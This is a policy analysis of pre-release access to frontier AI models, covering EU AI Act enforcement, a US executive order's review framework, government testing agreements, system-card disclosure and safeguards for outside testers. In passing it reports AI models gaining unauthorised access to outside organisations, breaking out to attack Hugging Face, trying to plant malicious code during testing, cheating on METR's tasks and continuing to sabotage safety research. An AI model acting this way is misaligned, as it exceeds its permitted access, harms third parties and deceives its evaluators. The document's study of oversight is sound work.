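Several members of the European Parliament saw Anthropic's restrictions as a threat to the EU's independence. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin demanded access "on equal terms", while Washington opposed wider sharing. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned that selective distribution creates a bottleneck and that European banks were especially exposed because of their ageing software. The counterarguments were more practical. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic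 might want only the best external testers and as few leaks as possible. He called the AI Office an "unknown quantity", whereas Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record. Hans de Vries, formerly on the management board of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, thought companies could already fix many flaws with less capable models.

On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on terms for "secure access". heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company, and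 argued that the AI Office should be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only in September. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that the agency also received GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6-Cyber it already had. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that ENISA did not get the newer version 5.1.

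An agency that only tests an unreleased model does not put it on the market, because the exception in Article 2(8) covers testing. The exception would not apply if ENISA used such a model to protect EU networks. The answer would then depend on whether supplying a public body for free was a commercial activity, which it probably would be for a company that hoped to sell to European governments.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

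Until August, the AI Office could only request information and access from developers. It can now demand both, and it can order a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission still describes technical discussions with developers as its first choice, with formal powers for cases where those are not enough. Staffing may limit enforcement, since only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

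In May, Regnier said that once these powers began, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed. The Commission clearly has the power to demand access to a model on the Union market, but a developer that had never supplied its model in the Union could contest the demand. The five-step test therefore also affects which models the AI Office can inspect.

The Commission first used the powers to send leading developers requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

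In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

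Some lawyers contend that the research exemption in Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act. Their argument is reasonable if the model was entirely new and nobody in the Union had received it. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that its guidance counts cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of the company as serious incidents. Its answer is stronger if an earlier version from the same pre-training run was already on sale in Europe, because under its approach the model had then already been placed on the market before the testing.

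The Commission could have settled more of this in advance. Orrick observed in 2025 that the guidelines barely explained the duties that apply during development, although the Commission had said that the AI Office would clarify them. If the lawyers are right, a developer may have no duty under the Act to report that its new model attacked another company while a red-teamer with early access was testing it. As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a decision on the point, fined a developer or recalled a model.

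## Government access before release

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months to get access to Mythos. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain often receive new models before the public does, under voluntary arrangements with developers. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary federal review of advanced models, and they finished the framework at the start of August.

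As with companies, how to label a public body's access to a model depends on whether the body tests the model or uses it for its own work, not on how it got the model.

### Testing a model and working with it

The government organisations that tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic were evaluating it, because their work produced knowledge about the model. California's exception covers such evaluation. ENISA, by contrast, joined Glasswing, which Anthropic set up for defensive security work. If ENISA does the same work as the other members, it is using the model, even though it may also learn about it.

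In the spring of 2026, the US government treated testing Anthropic's models separately from using them. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models. Meanwhile, the government's testing partnership with Anthropic, through CAISI, was still "ongoing", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

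Some government testing serves the state more than the developer. One stated aim of CAISI's agreements is to help officials understand international competition in AI. Such testing is still evaluation, because officials are studying the model itself.

Cyber tests are harder to classify. If an agency tests a model on real software, any flaws the model finds are real too, so the agency could patch them in its own systems and an intelligence service could exploit them in someone else's. Testing on prepared targets avoids this problem, as does an agreement that limits the agency to evaluation and closes its accounts when the test ends. If the agency wants to keep the model for its own work, the developer can open separate accounts under separate terms and label that access as use.

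### The testing agreements since 2024

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memorandums of understanding that would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release.

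On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. Anthropic and OpenAI have updated memorandums too.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
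|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join them |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Before public availability, with further assessment after deployment |
| Subject | Capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | Mainly capabilities and risks that bear on national security |
| Version | "Major new models" | Often a version with reduced or no safeguards |
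| Testers | The institute, which planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback | CAISI, with evaluators from across government |
| Setting | Not specified | Can include classified environments |

The version of a model that a government tests depends on what the government wants to learn. Removing the model's refusals helps to show what it can do, but testing the safeguards requires leaving them on, as the American and British institutes did when they attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. A finding about a version with reduced safeguards does not describe the product that customers will get.

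NIST's announcements don't mention a deadline for the tests or any power to stop a launch. The 2026 agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can release a model despite an unfavourable result.

The announcements include no promise of public reports. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. A public report on such a model could reveal a product its developer hasn't announced, and the findings of a classified test may be secret. Outsiders therefore can't count on CAISI to confirm a developer's claim of government testing, and may have only the system card.

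Britain's AI Security Institute dates from the first international AI safety summit, in 2023. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the institute evaluates what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Developers have typically given it models before public release, but they can decline. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined twice in September 2026.

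### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its full text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced cyber abilities. Section 3 provides for five steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cybersecurity, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
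3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government can work together to choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

The designation is much narrower than "frontier model" in California's law or "systemic risk" in the EU's. It depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered on that ground. It is also harder to predict, because developers can compare their training computation with a statute's threshold, but they will know the order's threshold only if officials choose to tell them.

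The access in step 4 comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but the order does not limit it to testing. A separate clause in section 2 clearly concerns use, since it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order's examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A hospital that gets a covered model this way before general sale is a partner using the model, even though a government programme arranged the access.

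Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for developing or releasing a model. This rules out a licence based on the order, but not a restriction based on another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought officials had turned the review into a licence could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

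### What "other trusted partners" implies

Read literally, the phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the government is one too. The order's stated purpose for giving trusted partners early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. If the government gets the model for the same purpose, an agency could use it for its own defence during the 30 days.

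But "other" may be loose drafting. In the next clause the government helps select the trusted partners, which would be odd if the government were one of them. The order also has developers "provide" the government with access but "release" models to partners, which suggests the drafters thought of government review as happening before a release, even a limited one.

The order's wording can't determine how a state statute applies, so the classification of an agency's access still depends on what the agency does with the model. But the word "other" weakens any assumption that government access before release is always for testing. The order has no terms that limit the agency to evaluation, so a developer that relies on California's exception should be able to point to such terms elsewhere.

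The phrase also means that the 30 days end at the planned release to partners rather than to the public, so the government could have a model before a programme like Glasswing begins. Mythos Preview predates the order, but its dates illustrate the effect. Anthropic's staff got an early version on 24 February. If the government had received it that day and used the full 30 days, the first partners could have started on 26 March, 12 days before the public announcement. Many of them actually started before 26 March.

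The nonprofit group Protect Democracy reads the 30 days more strictly. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the review's secrecy, describes them as "exclusive access" before developers can provide the model to any other entity. The order doesn't contain the word "exclusive" and mentions only release to partners, so under its wording a developer could let an outside red-teamer test the model during the same 30 days.

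### Washington's say over who else gets a model

The US government was already trying to influence who got Mythos before the review existed. It opposed wider sharing of Mythos Preview while European politicians were asking for access. Anthropic nevertheless extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries on the day Trump signed the order. The government then intervened over the next generation of models.

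According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June. Within 90 minutes, access to both models was suspended worldwide. The bureau relied on an export-control power that, the complaint alleges, no one had ever used to control access to an AI model. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to "trusted partners" designated by government agencies. The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them are not public. The bureau lifted all its controls on both models on 30 June.

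Earlier objections had concerned a larger preview, but the directive took Fable 5, which was already on general sale, away from ordinary customers. Agencies then decided which organisations could use the more capable Mythos 5. Even though the government chose these partners, their access was still external deployment because they used the model in their own work.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. The reason was security. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, officials and OpenAI considered the model "on par" with Mythos, and OpenAI agreed to the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and hoped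 to launch more widely a couple of weeks later.

The government's role appeared to grow in July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its similar cybersecurity programme. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* went further, reporting that both partner lists now required government approval.

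The Next Web linked the change to Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July. Under the executive order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but the order gives it no power over who uses a model. If officials were choosing partners through Gold Eagle, they were going beyond its published purpose.

### A review framework without a public text

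The White House finished the framework for the review by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the cyber test but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

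On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the text comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration join the review, and the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

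Axios writes that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but doesn't specify whose employees. The rule would be an ordinary safeguard against leaks if it covers government employees. If it covers the developer's employees, the review would interrupt internal deployment, and engineers using the model to write training code might have to stop for a month. The rule is more likely to mean government employees, given the order's concern with insider risk, but a developer would need the order's text to be sure.

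Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. Officials can learn more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but this leaves less time to fix any problems they find. That model may also differ from the versions partners use. Reviewers testing the final Mythos Preview, for example, would have missed the severe incidents with earlier versions.

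Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the filings, which include a motion for a preliminary injunction to get the documents quickly. The group wants the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It argues that companies can't find out why they were excluded, and that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen. It also says outside evaluators don't know whether the review tests for break-outs like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

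There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber test secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. But Protect Democracy isn't asking for the test, and that reasoning doesn't apply to the list of partners or the criteria for joining it. Secrecy on those points also favours the companies that are included. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right called for publication, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The White House had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News.

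Because the text is missing, a label like "trusted partner" is little help in classifying an access programme. It shows that the government accepted the recipient, but not whether the recipient is testing the model or using it, which version it has, or how long it has access.

### American testers before British ones

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico revealed the request on 24 September. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, says the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy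 with every new frontier model".

Kelly connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. If those were the models involved, the British institute could soon use them like any other customer. But it would have lost the chance to report problems before launch, and an ordinary account would not have given it a version with fewer safeguards.

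The request follows the order's sequence if the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", but it is unclear whether the framework allows a foreign government to be one. Treating the institute as a trusted partner would also blur the distinction between testing and use, because an institute that only evaluates a model poses less risk to US systems than a company that uses the model in its business. The institute's access still carries some risk, since any additional copy or account is another target for thieves.

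The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the British institute early access for safety testing. The Straits Times, which carried Reuters' account of that report, called the change a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. An American developer can therefore let both institutes test at the same time, as envisaged in the 2024 agreements, when the US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart. The episode lasted less than three weeks in public and never depended on a published rule.

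### Voluntary testing or approval?

The White House maintains that developers make their own release decisions. An official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for releases. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes another statement that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise describes the framework as an invitation to the developers.

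The text of the order supports them. Section 3 describes every step for developers as something they "would be able to" do, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. OpenAI had also been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the directive to Anthropic, so its cooperation wasn't simply a reaction to that directive. Axios's source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not to a sudden change of policy.

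The evidence for approval comes from officials' actions. They asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 five weeks before the framework was finished. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said no voluntary framework existed yet, and concludes that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had sent Anthropic the directive, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios's source. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that even the order effectively gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access.

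The two sides are partly talking about different things. CAISI's agreements are about agreeing to testing, and there is no indication that CAISI has used them to block a launch. The dispute is about deciding when to release a model and to whom.

It matters whether a developer can refuse the government's request. No developer in these cases refused and went ahead anyway. OpenAI accepted a limit it disliked, less than two weeks after the government had shown with Anthropic that it could have a model withdrawn in an hour and a half. It is hard for a developer to treat a request from a government with that power as optional, even if the official making it never mentions the power. For the most capable models in June and July 2026, the government was in effect approving the early partners.

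This arrangement was still weaker than a licensing system. Developers did not have to file an application or meet a published standard, and the restrictions were brief. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks and later withdrew its request about British testers. Since August, the arrangement has been harder to judge because the rules that might show how much choice developers have are not public.

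The administration has since added commitments that are equally hard to classify. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. Ten days later, the White House task force on AI declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force named no penalty for companies that do not comply, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

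On 3 December, the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. If the auditors get models before release, their access is evaluation as long as they only check the models. An auditing firm that also used a model to serve other clients would be a business partner for that work.

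Government approval of a partner also doesn't change whether the partner's access counts as deployment. The companies that received GPT-5.6 under the June arrangement were outsiders, and any that used it in their own business were part of a limited external deployment. OpenAI could not have avoided a California transparency report by describing their access as part of a government review. California's law makes an exception only when it conflicts with a federal contract. An informal request is not a contract, and a memorandum of understanding may not be one either.

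## What to disclose about early access, and when

A developer can comply with California's reporting duty without telling anyone when outsiders first used a model or how many used it. Beyond the required report, developers decide what to publish, what to give only to a regulator or auditor, and when.

### From first access to system card

Few developers publish the date an outsider first used a model. The table gives the earliest date on the public record for four models, so the real gaps may be longer.

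| Model | First known outside access | System card | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, by paying subscribers; start of any earlier testing unknown | 16 April 2025 | At least 22 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | By 1 August 2025, by METR; exact start unknown | 7 August 2025 | At least 6, probably about 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | By 26 March 2026, by early access customers; exact start unknown | 7 April 2026 | At least 12 |
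| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Evaluators: before 26 June 2026, start unknown; preview partners: 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | Evaluators: unknown; partners: 0 |

The date for GPT-5 comes from a forum comment by Lucas Sato of METR, who mentions an interim report METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August. METR had three weeks with the model before launch, so its access probably began in mid-July. The date for Mythos Preview is the date of Nolan's article about the leak. The public learned of the early customers before Anthropic's announcement only because of that leak.

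A three-week gap is reasonable if only evaluators had the model, because they need time to produce findings. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos Preview matter more because customers were using both models without a card. Developers can avoid such gaps, as OpenAI did by publishing its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the day the partner preview began. A fuller card followed on 9 July.

Long waits before launch go back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

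### What the cards reveal about outside testers

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic names METR and Epoch AI as testers of the model's autonomy but reports none of their results separately. Most of the detailed findings come from unnamed testers. One group gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. In a cybersecurity test, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task estimated to take an expert at least ten hours. It failed a similar test on simulated industrial equipment.

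Another test shows why a card should identify the version tested. Testers placed the model partway through an attempt to compromise AI safety research and checked whether it would continue. An early snapshot continued in 12% of cases, a later one in 7%, and Opus 4.6 in 3%. A reader who saw only the first number would overestimate how often the later snapshot continued.

Anthropic doesn't state how long any of these testers had access, although it describes the automated research tests as "severely time constrained". The length matters because a short test can show only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails a task after three days of testing might have succeeded after three weeks, so readers who don't know how long the testers had can't tell how much weight to give a failure.

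OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 names five outside evaluators and gives findings from each. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release snapshots and a "railfree" version, which had the biological content filters off. SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Irregular, a security company, reported that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model completed a 32-step simulated network attack in seven of ten attempts, up from two of ten for GPT-5.5.

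The institute also reported that, during an impossible task, the model ran code on an external service with non-sensitive credentials and set off a security alert in the institute's own systems. Nobody was hurt, so the event would almost certainly fall below California's threshold for a reportable incident. The public knows about it only because the institute told OpenAI and OpenAI published it.

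A developer's summary is a poor substitute for the evaluator's own report. METR (2026) tried to measure how long software tasks could be, in human working time, before GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half of them. It got about 11 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In its summary, OpenAI left out the figures and suggested that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and greater persistence. OpenAI did link to METR's report, so readers can compare the two accounts. Anthropic had to correct the Mythos Preview card the day after publication because its description of a model welfare assessment by Eleos AI Research did not match the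 latest version of Eleos's report.

### What evaluators may publish

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and its report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information and not judge its conclusions. METR writes that it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

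OpenAI also required review and approval of METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For the GPT-5 report, Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said the redactions did not affect the conclusions.

These cases are reassuring about how OpenAI used its power, but they all involve fairly favourable conclusions. For example, METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol unable to fully automate AI research. Nobody outside a company can know how it would treat a report that found its model too dangerous to launch. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but METR still depends on the developers for access.

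Confidentiality also explains many of the unknown dates in the table. In February, METR (2026) described how it protects information about non-public models. Only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with, when the evaluation takes place and what the model can do. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff are wary even of denying that they have access to a model, since a few denials would let a listener work out which one they do have. A developer that wants outsiders to know when testing began must therefore publish the date itself or explicitly allow the evaluator to do so.

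Developers have good reason to protect technical secrets, and METR considers reviews for that purpose reasonable. A better agreement would let the developer remove confidential details but not block the evaluator's overall conclusion. The card should state the terms, whatever they are, as METR does in its own reports.

### Adapting a list made for internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures, in four categories, about models that do privileged work inside a company. Most of the questions also make sense for access by outsiders. The last column of the table adds items for early access that are not on their list.

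| Category | What Charnock and colleagues ask | What to add for early access |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones; its scores on benchmarks for automating AI research; its share of the computation spent on running models internally; new abilities in areas such as cyberattack | Which snapshot each group received, and how it differs from the final model |
| Usage | Which tasks the model does; how long it works without human steering; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how | Number and type of recipients; their purposes; dates, countries and commercial terms |
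| Safety mitigations | Which monitoring and controls are in place; how the company has stress-tested them; results of tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model | Which refusals, filters and monitoring applied to each group |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; which behaviours the company watches for and how it will respond; how it reviews its practices; how many employees have access, and how senior they are | How the developer vetted recipients; whether a government chose them; what testers may publish; how outsiders report problems |

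Two of the original questions, on the share of internal computation and the review of changes to the training pipeline, concern the developer's own use of the model, so the answers reveal little about how a bank or a red-teamer uses it. The developer should still answer them if its staff are using the same model.

Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they think offer large benefits with little downside: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, the differences in capability from public models, the safety mitigations, and the human review of the training pipeline. The first three apply to early access unchanged. A developer could replace the fourth with the number and type of recipients and the safeguards each group had. This information gives a rough idea of how widely a risky model has spread and discloses almost nothing about how it works.

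Anthropic named its launch partners for Glasswing and gave a count for the others. OpenAI described the first users of GPT-5.6 only as "a small group of trusted partners" and told the US government about their participation. Naming a security firm or a power company could make it a target, so developers sometimes have a reason to give names only to an authority, but withholding the number of partners is much harder to justify.

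### What early disclosure costs

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with systems that outsiders can't see, in which regulators need information to oversee a company but can get that information only through oversight. They contrast this with medicine, where American companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. An early private notice would do something similar for AI. Early disclosure is also more useful because a finding that arrives after general availability can't influence the decision to launch.

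Charnock and colleagues add that a written record lets others check a company's later claims, and they cite research in which employees tended to work better when they expected an audit. They also set out the costs that developers may face:

- Trade secrets: details about a model's family or its share of computation could alert competitors to a new pre-training run long before release.
- Security: a description of particular monitors or classifiers could help attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade them.
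- Racing: signs that a company is moving computation to internal work could push its rivals to speed up their own AI research.
- Reputation: a company that has to publish unflattering findings may stop looking for them.

Their main remedies are redaction, delay and private reporting. A company can publish a general account of its safeguards and send the specifics to a regulator or an auditor. It can tell regulators which family a model belongs to shortly before it tells the public. If even a summary could encourage racing, the company can limit itself to reporting in private or under a non-disclosure agreement.

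Redaction works well for security, since readers can learn that monitoring exists without learning how to beat it. Delay suits secrets that soon lose their value, such as the existence of an unannounced model. Neither does much to protect a company's reputation. Reporting privately to a regulator reduces the public embarrassment, but Charnock and colleagues concede that the regulator may still dislike what it reads.

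The Mythos Preview card gives an example of private reporting. The model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, and Anthropic needed to show that AI systems were not already accelerating its research. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances, who confirmed that earlier models had given them little help. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish and gave external reviewers more information instead. This keeps the details secret, but the public benefits only if the reviewers are free to say publicly that they were not convinced. A government can also keep what it learns private, as the White House has done with its review framework.

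Reports are also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their written claims could later be held against them. This seems optimistic when nobody outside the company can tell that a claim is wrong. They also propose giving evaluators such as METR enough access to check what the company reports, which is a stronger answer.

### Choosing the moment

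It makes more sense to tie disclosure to what outsiders are doing with the model than to its announcement or general availability. The developer chooses when to announce a model, and partners may have it for weeks beforehand, as happened with Mythos Preview. General availability is a worse trigger because it may never come.

When the first outsider gets access for any purpose, the developer should record the date, the recipient, the version and the safeguards, and send this record to a regulator or an auditor. The developer doesn't need to publish anything yet, since news of a powerful unreleased model could attract thieves.

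The public card should appear by the time a partner starts using the model for its own business. Besides what California requires, it should include the number and type of recipients, the date access began, the safeguards for each group, and what outside evaluators found. If the developer withholds details that would help attackers, it should commit to a date for publishing them. It should also prepare a short public statement in case the news gets out first, as it did with Mythos Preview.

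A long preview needs updates. For internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the model's use changes significantly. Applied to Glasswing, this rule would have required an update when Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, 56 days after the card. Updates can be short if little has changed. Charnock and colleagues endorse Delaney and colleagues' proposal that a report's depth should depend on how much the model's capability or risk has increased since the last one.

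When the model becomes generally available, the developer should publish an updated card that explains how the final model differs from the preview version and what went wrong during the preview. By then, the developer can usually name the testers and say when they had access, because the model is no longer secret.

In the invented case, the private record would state that the three volunteers had two weeks with a snapshot that did not refuse requests and had no tools or internet access. The later card would add what they found about biological weapons, without dangerous details. It should also disclose that their agreement allowed them to report only to the developer, so that readers know the volunteers could not have publicly objected to the developer's account of their work.

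## Safeguards for testers, partners and evaluators

Both the private record and the public card should list the safeguards for each group of outsiders. A developer can set most safeguards separately for each account, so two organisations using the same model may face very different restrictions.

The restrictions guard against a recipient misusing the model and against the model doing harm on its own while carrying out an ordinary instruction. Vetting recipients reduces only the danger of misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is about as trustworthy a recipient as a developer could find, but Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project while AISI was testing it in July 2026.

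### What a developer can vary

| Safeguard | Why a developer might relax it | Why it might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Evaluators can't measure an ability that the model refuses to show | A version without refusals is dangerous if it leaks |
| Real-time filters | They block some legitimate work in security and biology | They stop a harmful exchange before it does damage |
| Monitoring | Partners may send confidential code or customer data | Without it, the developer may never learn of misuse |
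| Identity checks | They take time and can exclude small organisations | Other safeguards may assume that the user is honest |
| Contract terms | Strict secrecy can stop partners from warning others | They give the developer grounds to close an account |
| Limits on internet access | Some tasks need downloads, and real attackers are online | A model can't attack systems it can't reach |
| Security of the access route | Extra login steps slow down testers | One leaked credential bypasses all the vetting |

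Removing trained refusals requires a separate version of the model, but a developer can switch off filters for a single account without changing the model. This makes filter exemptions easy to grant, including by mistake.

Contract terms can be too strict as well as too loose. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that Anthropic revised its position on 18 May so that Mythos users could share information about cyber threats with others who might be exposed to them. Confidentiality protects a developer's secrets, but here it could have left other organisations unaware of flaws in their own software.

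### Exemptions for evaluators and partners

Evaluators need exemptions because a test with the filters off shows what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. Developers also need to know how the altered versions behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes separate alignment assessments of a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and of Claude Gov, a version for government.

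Partners need exemptions from safety filters because defensive work often looks like an attack. A penetration tester may need working attack code, and a filter based only on the request can't distinguish her from a criminal. The developer can vet the person instead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counts access controls for trusted users, who are exempt from its classifiers, among the company's standing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Treating exemptions as part of the safeguards is reasonable as long as the vetting is about as reliable as the filter it replaces.

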